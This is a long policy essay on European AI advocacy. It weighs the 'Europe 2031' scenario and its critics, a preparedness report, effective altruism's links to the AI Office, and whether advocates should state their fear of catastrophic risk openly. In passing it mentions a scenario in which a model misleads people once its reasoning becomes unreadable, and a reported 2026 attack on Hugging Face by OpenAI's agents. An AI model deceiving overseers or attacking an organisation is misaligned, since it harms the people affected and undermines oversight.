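- In 2029 the United States rations the most advanced AI by country. Most of Europe lands in the second tier, and American cloud companies halve its share of computing power.
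- By 2030 the leading American AI company is buying struggling European carmakers and turning their plants into robot factories.
- In 2031 Washington demands control of ASML. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or wither in isolation.

In the epilogue, set in 2034, Caroline has emigrated to the United States.

An AI safety researcher would probably have centred the story on the events of 2028, because a model can mislead people far more easily if they can't read its reasoning. The summary of Europe 2031 presents those events as a setback for the AI Office and then moves on to chipmaking machines.

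Two days after publication, the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals and anyone outside the United States from using its latest Fable model. The scenario had placed the first such restriction in 2029. Negele thought the order somewhat vindicated the forecast, but said many people in AI governance had expected something like it.

### Five recommendations, none of them a safety rule

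Europe 2031 recommends large investments in computing power, a coalition of middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and labour reform on the Danish model, which makes it easier to dismiss workers and supports those who lose their jobs. It also calls for Europe to build on its strengths in robotics and offer the public a hopeful account of what AI could do.

The first recommendation has caused most of the argument. Europe would host tens of gigawatts of computing capacity, using special economic zones and faster permits. It would build much of this with American providers, on terms that keep the data centres under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to the best models. Juijn told Science|Business that he would prefer European owners and sustainable power, but that this was "just not feasible anymore". He also wants a European cloud industry, and described the American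 partnerships as an intermediate solution while it grows.

The target is for Europe to host 15 percent of the world's AI computing power by 2031. Frederike Kaltheuner, who has long worked on technology policy and advises the AI Now Institute, used the scenario's own demand forecast to calculate that Europe would go from about 2 gigawatts today to 55. Running continuously, 55 gigawatts would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024.

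None of the five recommendations concerns model testing, incident reporting or loss of control. The closest is a remark that the middle powers could use their joint leverage to "demand safer, more reliable models". Europe 2031 therefore asks for different policies as well as using different language.

### Why the authors left out bioweapons and loss of control

Europe 2031 anticipates this complaint in its FAQ, which says that the scenario deliberately focuses almost entirely on sovereignty and that other aspects of AI are "arguably more pressing". The FAQ also says there is a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong through misuse, concentration of power or a failure to align it with human values, and that the worst cases include human extinction. It strongly supports the Code of Practice. None of this appears in the five recommendations.

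In the debate that Jahangir hosted in July, Negele said the group had received a lot of criticism for not focusing more on national security risks. He said he cares a great deal about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that the group had struggled with whether to make them more prominent. They decided that the story worked better with one thread. He called the result agitprop, meant to start a discussion about sovereignty.

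Negele's storytelling reason is a good one for keeping engineered pandemics out of a novella, but it doesn't explain the recommendations, because the summary could have added a sixth bullet point to its five. The recommendations have to rest on the reason given in the FAQ, that Europe must preserve its "agency and leverage if it is to do anything at all", including reducing the risks of AI.

Juijn gave the fullest version of this argument. The AI Act works, he said, because American companies don't want to lose European customers. If computing power becomes very scarce in the next few years, as the group expects, those companies will be able to sell everything they can run to other buyers and will have little reason to accept European rules. Data centres in Europe would restore some of the lost influence. In the worst case, he told Schaefer, Europe could cut the power to American-owned data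 centres, but only if they were in Europe.

The argument is that Europe's market will stop being enough to make companies obey its rules, that data centres will give Europe something else to bargain with, and that Europe will use its stronger position to make AI safer. Someone who cares only about European power needs only the first two claims to be true, but an AI safety advocate needs all three.

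The first part is uncertain but reasonable. Max von Thun, in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, replies that market access is still one of Europe's best sources of leverage. He cites an estimate that AI companies confined to the United States would have to earn an average of $2,400 a month per worker from 70 million office workers. If that is roughly right, they can't afford to leave Europe. But the estimate assumes that they depend on selling to office workers, and a company short of computing power might earn more by running its models for fewer, richer customers.

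The second part is weaker. Kaltheuner points out that in the scenario Washington cuts Europe's computing allocation by an ordinary executive decision, and she doubts that any guarantee would hold once it disadvantaged the United States. Juijn answers that Europe could switch off the power, which gives Europe some leverage. But European hospitals, banks and factories would by then be running on the same machines, so switching them off would hurt Europe too, and Washington would know that.

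The third part of the argument, that a stronger Europe would insist on safer models, rests mainly on Europe's record of defending fundamental rights, including in AI. The Code of Practice is a fair example. But in the weeks after the scenario appeared, the EU amended the AI Act and postponed some of the Act's duties, and a government that has just paid for many data centres has a new reason to keep them in use. The claim may be true, but *Europe 2031* barely argues for it, even though everything it says about safety depends on it.

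### Objections from people worried about safety

Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the scenario less than two weeks after its publication, at a conference in Leuven on large-scale AI risks. He told Schaefer that Europe should not copy the American model of "hyperscalers and huge, autonomous models" because of the safety consequences. (Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.) He added that the story ignored European successes such as the Code of Practice.

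Part of this objection may rest on a misreading that also appears in the article. Schaefer writes that Europe 2031 advocates competing at the frontier of the technology. But its summary says Europe is unlikely to still be able to compete in large language models, and Juijn said Europe should assume that "we have lost that competition". The data centres would mostly run American models, so Europe would not be building huge autonomous models of its own. This does not affect Uuk's point about the hyperscalers, because Europe would still be helping them to grow.

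Whether that makes AI more dangerous depends on whether the new data centres add to the world's total. According to ARY News' *Europe’s viral doomsday scenario explained*, Petropoulos argues that they don't, because the world can build only a limited number of data centres each year, so the choice is how many of them should be in the United States. Kaltheuner accepts much the same point about chips, writing that every gigawatt built in Europe is one not built in Virginia or the Gulf.

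This is a good reply for the next few years but less convincing over the whole period of the plan, because the first recommendation also calls for investment in energy and semiconductors. If that investment succeeded, the supply of data centres would grow, and some of the new capacity would go to the companies whose speed worries Uuk.

The longest objection on safety grounds is Sarah Weiler's *Europe 2031* (2026), an EA Forum response to the scenario of the same name. Weiler, a doctoral researcher, studies how people make foreign policy when the evidence is inconclusive. She shares the scenario authors' frustration with European inaction, says they deserve respect, and stresses that she spent only three or four hours on the essay.

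Her main complaint is that the story presents one risk and one kind of remedy and hides the assumptions that connect them. It assumes that data centres would protect Europe from American pressure even though the leading AI companies would still be American. It also assumes that the new capacity won't speed up AI development, or that the extra speed isn't worth resisting, and that the important conflict is between countries rather than between a few very powerful companies and everyone else. She thinks these assumptions rest on a belief that countries cannot agree to slow down. In a later comment she compares the authors to Anthropic, which in her view decided that a race was inevitable and that it was best to finish near the front.

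A commenter who writes as EffectiveAdvocate defended the scenario two days later. The commenter argued that a story exists to change minds and get people to act, so readers shouldn't judge it as an analysis, any more than they would expect a fire alarm to do the work of a fire safety report. EffectiveAdvocate added that Europe 2031 openly limits itself to how Europe could keep its agency and leaves open what Europe should do with it, so readers can't infer from that choice what its authors care about. The commenter also argued that Europe can't do much about concentrated power or international agreements without power of its own, and asked Weiler whether she had really seen less debate since the scenario came out.

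Weiler admitted that she had no idea, since she doesn't work in Brussels and it was too early to tell. She largely accepted the point about genre and agreed that the authors were entitled to a narrow subject, but she didn't accept that their remedy could be equally narrow. A very large programme of data centres might speed up AI, enrich the leading American companies and weaken European standards, whether or not the authors meant to write about those effects. She thinks they should discuss them, or at least that readers should.

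Weiler is more persuasive on the recommendations, and EffectiveAdvocate on the story. A story can leave subjects out, but anyone who proposes spending Europe's money on one remedy has to address its side effects, even if they belong to a subject the proposal has set aside. The narrow-focus defence is also weaker here because these authors say they believe there is a serious chance that advanced AI kills everyone, and a plan's effect on that chance is hardly a separate topic.

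The charge that Europe 2031 treats a race as inevitable is harder to settle. Europe 2031 recommends that the middle powers mediate between the United States and China, and says this could turn out to be their "most important role". Someone who thought agreement was impossible would not recommend mediation. But the recommendation takes up one sentence of the summary, in a list where the data centres come first.

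### Critics with other reasons

Most of the named critics are not AI safety advocates, and their objections do not depend on whether anyone involved worries about extinction. Kaltheuner leans towards the view that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly and unevenly, as others have. Two of the critics work at Open Markets Institute Europe: von Thun, who works on monopoly power, and Giorgos Verdi, who thinks the story is unfair to Commission officials. Zach Meyers, of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, told Schaefer that public spending on partnerships with American companies would give Europe a false sense of security. He would rather Europe concentrated on chip machines, chip packaging and specialised models.

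Kaltheuner's essay is the most thorough of these. She argues that the recommendations make sense only if several uncertain assumptions all hold. AI would have to spread through the economy in years rather than decades. The best models would have to stay far ahead of the rest, but she cites an Epoch AI estimate that the gap has shrunk from as much as two years in 2023 and 2024 to three or four months. Using the best models would also have to be worth more to Europe than the American companies charge for them.

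If competing models become interchangeable, Europe will have paid a lot for access to something cheap. If the companies prevent this by embedding their products so deeply that customers can't leave, Europe will have helped to lock itself in. She writes that the scenario describes at length what happens if Europe fails to act on a true forecast, but leaves out the harm of acting on a false one.

Negele conceded much of this. He agreed that the scenario is a bet and that Europe should plan for other futures, and said he had urged officials to do more of this. He argued that computing power would remain valuable even if models became interchangeable, because it would still determine how much a country could use them. He also denied that the group wants public funds spent on computing power, but the summary calls for both public and private capital for energy, semiconductors and data centres.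 Negele had said at the start that he spoke only for himself, so the authors may disagree on this point.

After several weeks of closed meetings, Kaltheuner also thought the scenario had moved policymakers from asking how Europe could become sovereign to asking how it could get access to American models, whatever it took. If so, a story about sovereignty led its readers to ask for something close to dependence. But hers is the only account of those meetings, and she was arguing against the scenario when she gave it.

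These critics and the AI safety advocates agree only about the data centres. Kaltheuner warned in the debate that treating AI as exceptional leads governments to give up environmental and social goals they have already agreed on. AI safety advocates think AI is exceptional, so if Europe 2031 had put loss of control on its first page, Kaltheuner would probably have questioned that too. Her criticism is therefore little help in judging whether the authors abandoned a safety mission.

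### A report that kept safety on the list

CFG's preparedness report is the natural comparison, because it comes from the same small circle and appeals to the same concerns. Janků and colleagues start from five possible futures: AI progress slows down, a few companies dominate AI, the United States and China race, a serious incident leads to international agreements, or AI systems begin to improve themselves without human help. They drew up more than forty policies, had evaluators score them for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance in all five futures, and kept the twenty that did best.

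Many of the twenty measures would fit comfortably into Europe 2031, including special zones for data centres, a partnership with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, and a unified capital market. But the six measures listed as most urgent include funding for basic research on AI safety and research on making models harder to misuse. Further down, the list includes promoting the Code of Practice as a global baseline and developing ways to verify international agreements. Roughly a quarter of the list concerns the safety of advanced models. The descriptions of the five futures also mention catastrophic risk and the difficulty of keeping humans in charge of systems they don't understand, so a reader can see why those measures are there.

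The method has a drawback for safety. A policy has to be useful in all five futures to score well, and the method's stated preference is for robust and tractable measures over ones that suit a single scenario or are politically difficult. An emergency power to stop a company from training a model might matter more than any other law if AI began to improve itself, but it would be nearly useless if progress stalled, so it would probably fail this test. A published selection rule would then explain why the boldest safety measures were missing from the list, though their absence could look like mission drift.

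Readers may also take only what they like. The report warns governments not to treat its list of measures as a menu, arguing that the measures depend on one another. A minister who wants data centres can ignore this warning and will find a respectable argument for them in the report. But he would have to skip the safety research, and a colleague could point that out. The five recommendations of Europe 2031 contain no safety research to skip, so a colleague could not raise the same objection.

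### Drift or strategy?

Europe 2031 had no earlier mission to drift from as a project, because its authors came together to write it. But two of them, Juijn and Petropoulos, have a record of earlier work. In 2025 they wrote the Centre for Future Generations' plan for a European AI laboratory with three co-authors, including David Janků, who also worked on the preparedness report, and Max Reddel, who now runs Arq.

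In an undated description of *Advanced AI*, the programme they worked in, CFG wrote that "we still don't know what 'safe AI' is" and that it focused on this problem. The laboratory plan combined safety with competitiveness. Europe 2031 is about sovereignty and leaves safety to the FAQ. This sequence is limited evidence of drift, because it compares a web page, a policy plan and a piece of fiction, and five of Europe 2031's seven named authors had no part in the plan. The preparedness report also doesn't fit the pattern, since CFG gave safety research a prominent place in it after the big companies had signed the Code. As for whether the reason was borrowed, competitiveness was in the laboratory plan from the start, and Europe 2031 says its authors care deeply about Europe, so sovereignty may be a reason of their own for some of them.

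Their recommendations have certainly changed. The laboratory would have been a public European institution, which the Centre for Future Generations estimated would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Europe 2031 doesn't recommend it, and instead favours data centres built with American companies. Juijn has explained this change of mind, so others can dispute his reasoning. He thinks Europe has fallen too far behind to match the leading language models, though he would still fund some ambitious projects.

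Only the decision to keep the focus narrow explains why safety research disappeared as well. Europe can study how to keep AI under control without having the best language model, and the preparedness report recommends that it do so. The form of the scenario changed too. The fundraising pitch for CFG's five-futures project, Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, contrasted the project with "single-narrative approaches" and with betting on one future. Europe 2031 is a single narrative, as Weiler and Kaltheuner both complain.

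There is little evidence for the middle steps of the mechanism. The scenario found a new audience, but most of its authors worked in their free time, Arq paid only for things like the website and translation, and the group says it took no money from the AI industry, so there is no sign that a new funder steered the work. The group measured success by whether the debate became wider and more urgent. *Advanced AI programme finds a new home* likewise lists briefings, events and research cited in EU strategies among CFG's achievements. A critic could call this measuring success by approval, but most think tanks count such things because nobody can measure how much safer a briefing made a model.

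Both cases look like considered strategies. CFG published its criteria, and Europe 2031 explained its omission on the day it was published and defended it afterwards. Groups that have drifted from their mission don't usually write an FAQ about what they left out. The strategy behind the preparedness report is sounder for anyone whose main concern is catastrophic risk, because it doesn't depend on a stronger Europe choosing later to care about safety.

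Mission drift could still begin from here. In the FAQ, the authors invite talented people and philanthropic funders to help restore Europe's agency, and say they are already in touch with several. Those who answer will mostly care about Europe's agency, and some may never have thought about losing control of AI. If officials start to negotiate with American providers, the authors will have an easy opportunity to show what they want the agency for. They already propose European jurisdiction and guaranteed access as conditions for the data centres, and they could add that European evaluators must be allowed to test the models running there. They have written that AI might end in human extinction, so if they don't ask for that condition, it will be much harder to call their narrow focus a strategy.

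## Credibility: sounding alarmist against seeming to hide a motive

The Europe 2031 group wrote about human extinction in its FAQ, so nobody can embarrass its members by revealing that they fear it. If a journalist reports that other advocates share this fear but keep it out of everything they publish, officials may wonder what else those advocates have left unsaid. But officials may also see an advocate who talks about extinction as an alarmist, or as someone helping AI companies advertise how powerful their products are.

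### The charge of serving the industry

Some critics think warnings of extinction help AI companies avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. American cigarette executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry always played down its risks. He argues that AI executives are doing something new by claiming that their own products could one day wipe out civilisation. In his view, this claim makes present harms such as discrimination look small and suggests that only the makers of these systems can control them.

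Kayser-Bril infers the motive mainly from timing. In March 2023, while EU lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them kept to it. The Commission's 2021 documents had not listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but by September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen was repeating a warning of extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules designed by American companies, and within months, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He doubts that the executives planned this at a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that they saw the story worked and pushed ahead.

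The same events have another explanation. Non-profits organised both letters, the Future of Life Institute in March and the Center for AI Safety in May, and some of the people involved had worried about extinction for years. They had just gained an audience with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An executive may have signed a letter for selfish reasons, but that isn't why the non-profits organised the letters.

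The companies' lobbying also counts against the charge. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the EU lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called a draft of the Code of Practice "regulatory overreach". Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* summarises the wider finding that large technology companies, most of them American, pressed the Commission to weaken the Code. If talk of extinction was meant to avoid rules, it failed, and companies fought the rules directly. This only partly answers the charge, because the Code also covers copyright and Kayser-Bril's examples of executives who warn of extinction don't include any from Meta.

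In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development, Mistral and others in the industry accused American companies of wanting a slowdown for their own benefit. A slowdown suits whoever is ahead, but Mistral has an interest too, and it has lobbied for looser rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023, with Cédric O in charge of EU relations. O also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies said the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

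A warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be correct. An official who can't judge the technical claim will probably judge the speaker instead, and the companies' reputation then hurts the advocates' credibility. Segerie writes that when he discussed Anthropic's Mythos model with ministers' staff, they asked whether it was just hype. In every such meeting, he had to concede that Anthropic is very good at marketing before he could argue that the underlying trend was real.

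He also reports that Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, said after the AI summit in Delhi that talking about AGI is slightly discrediting in international policy circles, because people there hear the term as an American imperialist idea. If officials in Brussels hear it the same way, some of the credibility that advocates lose by sounding alarmist is lost because they sound American. An advocate with no ties to American companies could then avoid part of that loss without changing her message.

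### Effective altruism in the AI Office

When people suspect AI safety advocates of a hidden motive, they usually have effective altruism in mind. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* describes it as a loose movement of people who use evidence to decide where their money and time will help others most. Its three main causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI. The movement's reputation suffered badly when the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a vocal champion of the movement, received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

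While lawmakers in Brussels were still working on the AI Act, Politico described the Future of Life Institute, in an article relayed by NEWS.am, as a lobbying group backed by Musk and linked to a controversial ideology popular among tech billionaires. Some people worried that the institute distracted attention from more pressing problems. But most agreed that it had been effective, and Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it.

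In March 2026, attention moved from lobbyists to officials. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, a comment piece for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) writes that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. He says the movement's focus on catastrophe is increasingly influential and could affect how the Commission regulates AI companies. He contrasts this focus with a tradition of AI ethics centred on human rights.

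Whether officials have links depends on what counts as a link. A salary from a foundation, a short course and a conference talk ten years ago would all qualify, though they give very different grounds for concern. A list of links also doesn't show whether they influence what the Office does.

Some links between the AI safety field and Brussels are public because the people involved announced them. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute's EU team explained its mission to effective altruists while advertising for an EU policy analyst. Segerie, who founded a series of AI safety boot camps called ML4Good, writes proudly that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work at places like the AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and MATS, a research training programme. He doesn't say how many work at the AI Office, and attendees aren't necessarily effective altruists.

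Less is public about the officials, because the Commission does not name junior staff. In August 2026 Politico, as reported by the Greek business paper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, counted 37 people in the safety unit and identified two who worked there and one who had recently left. Matthieu Delescluse, the unit's head since January, is a career official who has worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no particular experience in AI safety. One of his colleagues came from Google in Zurich, and the one who left had evaluated models for OpenAI as a consultant. Delescluse has also spoken at an event run by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. A loose definition would count that as a link too, but almost anyone doing his job properly would acquire one.

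Virkkunen gave a slightly higher count in a written answer to Polish MEP Piotr Müller. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, she said the unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Müller had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, so her answer doesn't address Bertuzzi's claim. It doesn't contradict the claim either, since a cybersecurity specialist can also be an effective altruist.

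Some of the links may come from recruitment rather than any plan. Transformer attributes the AI Office's staffing problems partly to low pay. A unit that can't match company salaries will tend to attract people who want the job for other reasons, and fear of catastrophe is a strong one. Their outlook could still affect which risks they examine first, so journalists can reasonably ask about it. But an official who works mainly on loss of control may simply be following the Code, which lists it among the four risks that companies must assess. To show influence, a reporter would need to find a decision that other officials reading the same law would probably have made differently.

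*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation in the American student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, describes a "premeditated effort" behind the calls for a slowdown in the summer of 2026. It traces the organisers of an open letter through former employers, donations, conference appearances and an EA Forum account. These details may well be accurate, and they show that the organisers know one another and share funders. They don't show premeditation, because people who had feared the same thing for years would probably have reacted within days of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents even without a plan.

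That autumn the Trump administration joined the attack on effective altruism. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) cites an Axios report on a White House memo that called the movement catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. Official Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) adds that the memo described the movement as preferring to save "shrimp over families".

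AFP also carries a reply from Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism. He said the movement's ideas were strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them, and that the movement could explain them better. He saw the attention as a reason to open up rather than retreat, and said the movement was growing again.

This hostility followed very public warnings, including Amodei's open call for a slowdown, so secrecy can't be its only cause. Amodei says he is not an effective altruist, but his sister, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of the movement. Critics could therefore attack both his public statements and his personal connections. Advocates in Brussels who speak plainly should expect the same, and speaking plainly won't protect them if they keep quiet about their connections.

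### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate the tradeoff between sounding alarmist and seeming to hide a motive. An advocate wants officials to support a testing duty. If she says plainly that she fears losing control of AI, she wins their support 20 percent of the time. If she uses an instrumental argument, such as consumer trust, and nobody learns her motive, she wins it 35 percent of the time. If her motive comes out before they decide, the figure falls to 5 percent.

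If *p* is the chance of exposure, the instrumental argument wins support 35 × (1 − *p*) + 5 × *p* percent of the time, or 35 − 30*p*. This equals 20 when *p* is 0.5, so she does better by keeping her motive to herself if the chance of exposure is below 50 percent.

Exposure may also hurt other groups, since officials who catch one advocate will scrutinize her allies. Suppose four allied groups would lose five points of support each, or 20 in total. Including their losses, the value of the instrumental argument is 35 − 50*p*, which equals that of plain speech when *p* is 0.3. An advocate who puts the risk of exposure at 40 percent would still gain by using the instrumental argument, but her allies would lose more on average than she gained.

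Other assumptions move the balance a long way:

| Assumption | Chance of exposure at which the two are equal |
|---|---|
| The original numbers | 50% |
| Exposure also costs allied groups 20 points | 30% |
| The same, but plain speech also costs allies 5 points by making them look alarmist | 40% |
| Exposure costs allies 20 points, and plain speech wins 30% instead of 20% | 10% |
| Exposure lowers her own support only to 25%, and allies lose nothing | None: the instrumental argument always wins |

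If the incidents and warnings of 2026 made officials more willing to listen, advocates had more to gain from speaking openly about catastrophic risk, and even a small chance of being caught hiding their motive became hard to justify. But that chance doesn't matter if officials don't mind when they learn an advocate's motive. Lobbyists choose their arguments all the time, and officials are rarely shocked to discover that a carmaker who talks about jobs is also concerned about profits.

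There is a little evidence on how much exposure hurts. Politico's article did not stop the Future of Life Institute from influencing the AI Act, though the institute had never hidden its mission. By late 2023, Politico had also published two articles about effective altruists' influence on AI policy in Washington. Reporters there documented that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, had paid the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in government departments and congressional committees, an unusually strong kind of link. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a conversation posted on LessWrong, the users habryka and OliviaJ were both glad that the articles had come out. OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington, thought they had so far blocked very little of the work, but this was one person's impression from before the White House took an interest.

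Exposure also becomes more likely the longer a group keeps its secret. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent each year, the cumulative chance passes 30 percent in the fourth year and 50 percent in the seventh. By then the advocate may already have won the rule she wanted, but she will probably still be working with the same officials.

### Honesty as a duty and as a tactic

Someone who thinks it is wrong to mislead officials will find this calculation irrelevant, since misleading them would be just as wrong with no chance of exposure. Leahy and Gabe make the bluntest case for this view in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Leahy led the AI company Conjecture at the time, and Gabe is Gabriel Alfour, who later devised ControlAI's plan for briefing legislators. They describe investors, politicians and safety researchers they had met who want progress toward AGI to stop but think this is infeasible.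 These people argue for something milder, avoid saying anything strictly false and keep quiet about the rest. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because it hides people's beliefs in ways that predictably lead others to believe false things.

Much depends on the word "predictably" in this definition. An official who hears an advocate say that testing will help hospitals buy AI with confidence may form no opinion about what else she fears. But if he asks what worries her most and she says hospitals when her main worry is catastrophic risk, he will certainly form a false belief. By this definition, concealment is lying and translation usually isn't. Whether selection and silence count as lying depends on what the listener is likely to assume.

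Some readers replied that lies of omission are not lies. In *On lies and liars*, Alfour complains about one who argued that if witnesses have to promise "the whole truth" separately in the courtroom oath, leaving something out can't be a lie. The reader may be right about the word "lie", but the oath includes the phrase because a witness can badly mislead a court by leaving things out. A better defence of the advocate is that she isn't a witness, and officials know that people who lobby them select their arguments and can ask about what was left out.

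Leahy and Gabe ask whether a person should be honest even if he believes honesty increases the chance of doom. They answer yes, but most of their reasons are about consequences, such as harm to allies and a bad example for junior staff. Someone who expected different consequences would have little reason to agree. A purely moral argument, one that holds whether or not candour works, would need a different basis, such as the claim that an official who uses public power on an advocate's advice is entitled to know why the advocate gives it.

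Their strategic argument is also separate from the danger of exposure. They say people often told them that they were a minority and that most of the AI safety community didn't want to stop, because those who privately agreed with them had publicly endorsed something milder. AI companies then used this against them. If that is right, one group's silence reduces support for franker groups even if nobody finds out. In the invented example, a loss of 15 points among franker groups would cancel the whole advantage of keeping quiet, even without exposure.

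Many of the people Leahy and Gabe accused may not have held the belief they were supposedly hiding. The mild policy in question was "responsible scaling", in which companies tie their safety measures to the capabilities of their models. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers they named, replied that he had never hidden his views and had often said that slower development would lower the risk. Another commenter thought responsible scaling could bring the risk below 5 percent if a regulator enforced it well, and believed many of the accused thought policies short of a pause could reduce the risk enough. One of Christiano's colleagues objected to accusing people of bad faith without very strong evidence, because such accusations make further discussion almost impossible.

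This objection applies in Brussels too. A critic who reads a report on European sovereignty and concludes that its author is hiding a fear of extinction may be wrong, because some people who work on AI safety want European computing power for its own sake or think the chance of catastrophe is low.

The campaigners for candour also struggled to be candid themselves. In October 2023 an anonymous campaign called Control AI sent a truck around London's Parliament Square with a video of Christiano giving his estimates of doom. Commenters asked who was behind it. The campaign's website later named its director, Andrea Miotti, and said that he also worked at Conjecture. One commenter defended the anonymity as protection against unfair retaliation, much the same reason quiet advocates give. According to habryka, Alfour had also pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they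 would harm diplomacy with the company, though OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture. These episodes suggest that candour is hard to practise even for people who insist on it, though they don't refute Leahy and Gabe's argument.

OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and once shared its anger, but meeting officials softened that view. There are many steps between an AI takeover and a particular clause in a bill, so OliviaJ was often tempted to mention existential risk briefly and then discuss something true and easier to explain, such as terrorists using AI to make a bioweapon. OliviaJ still saw two problems with this habit. It misleads the listener about what the speaker thinks is important. It also conveys the wrong mood, because someone who talks calmly about balancing innovation and safety doesn't sound like they think everyone might die, so an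 official could hear every relevant fact without realising that the speaker is frightened.

Habryka considered hiding connections the serious wrong. He sympathised with people who don't have time to explain existential risk, but not with those who recruit fellow effective altruists into policy jobs and ask them to play down how well they know one another. He had heard that this was fairly common in Washington. He accepted secrecy where exposure would bring plainly unreasonable treatment, as for dissidents under a dictatorship or gay people in a hostile society. But he argued that after FTX, the public had good reason to want to know who in the movement was connected to whom. He feared that if officials discovered a close-knit group with power in government and couldn't tell who belonged to it, they would become paranoid about all of it.

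It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether someone is hiding a belief. In one of habryka's examples, a senator asked a policy expert how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were and how soon they might come. The expert said he didn't know. This looked like deliberate vagueness to habryka, but plenty of honest people would give the same answer.

### Disclosure, guests and a division of labour

Segerie urges people who work on AI governance to make their worldview public. An advocate could publish a signed account of what she fears, link to it from her organisation's website, and still open meetings with officials by talking about trust or cyberattacks. A reporter who found the page would have no secret to reveal, so the advocate would probably lose much less support than in the invented example.

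This doesn't prevent the damage from sounding alarmist. An opposing lobbyist will probably find the page before a busy official does, and will quote its most frightening sentence. The page also doesn't convey the mood that OliviaJ thought was missing, since few officials will look up an essay before a meeting about testing standards. OliviaJ's rule addresses some of what the page can't. It allows people to keep their distance from effective altruism and not bring it up, but requires them to answer honestly when asked and never ask friends to play down a connection.

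The two also considered a public overview of AI policy work in Washington that would name people and organisations, which a journalist could check. Both feared that naming people would make enemies or damage good plans, and habryka said he had promised to keep too many secrets to write it himself. Advocates in Brussels could more easily start by publishing their own organisations' funders, their staff's previous employers and any contracts with the AI Office.

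Officials can hardly publish manifestos about their employer's work. The Commission could instead report, without naming junior staff, how many people in the safety unit have worked for AI companies or advocacy groups, or received grants from them. The count would include people with experience at Google or OpenAI, which also raises questions about loyalty. Segerie tentatively suggests anonymous joint statements in which civil servants and company employees say what they already think in private. Such a statement might show that concern is common, but in Brussels it might also confirm the suspicion that unnamed officials share an agenda.

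Inviting an outside researcher to describe the danger can answer the charge of serving the industry, provided the researcher has no ties to AI companies. Segerie says he often ignores a problem until he hears about it from an independent source. But if the speaker and the host depend on the same foundation, the speaker will seem less independent, and a reporter can discover the connection as easily as the Stanford Review traced the careers of the letter's organisers. The host should also say whether it agrees with the speaker. Otherwise it can benefit from the warning and still disown the speaker if officials laugh.

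Groups could also divide the work, with some advising officials and others campaigning. Segerie concedes that open advocates can lose access, and says he feels this personally. International institutions invite CeSIA to technical and diplomatic meetings partly because they consider it serious, and he thinks groups that only campaign reach a "glass ceiling" there. But he argues that established policy fields have both insiders and outsiders, and that speaking frankly has become much less risky since Anthropic released its recent models.

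The arrangement works only if the insiders don't gain influence at the campaigners' expense. An adviser who tells an official that PauseAI is extreme, while privately sharing its fear, is doing what Leahy and Gabe complained about. She could instead say that the danger is real but a global pause is impractical, if that is what she thinks. Groups that plan this division of roles together should also disclose it. Pour Demain Europe has already advertised its role in coordinating AI safety organisations during the drafting of the Code. If advisers and campaigners privately agree on who will say what, officials who learn of it later may reasonably feel that both groups were managing them.

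## Whether rules defended with other reasons are easier to weaken later

Advocates need credibility while legislators are writing a law, and they need the law to last afterwards. In his essay on political will, Segerie calls a recommendation brittle when officials adopt it without its rationale. Once the measure becomes inconvenient or the situation changes, it may not last, because the people who inherit it don't really understand why it is there and can't defend it. He presents this as a leaning, not a universal rule.

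### The steps of the brittleness argument

The argument takes up only a few lines of the essay. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. A safety rule will at some point become inconvenient for people with influence.
2. It will then survive only if officials or legislators defend it.
3. They can't defend it well unless they know which danger it guards against.
4. They won't know this if advocates gave them a different reason.

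The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In November 2025, before many of the Act's duties had begun to apply, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus to simplify it.

A rule may not need defenders. An article of the Act can change only if the Commission proposes it and the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, so an article that nobody attacks stays in force even if every official has forgotten the reason for it. Forgetting does more damage to enforcement. If nobody at the AI Office sees the point of a duty, nobody will ask companies how they are meeting it, and the duty will have little effect.

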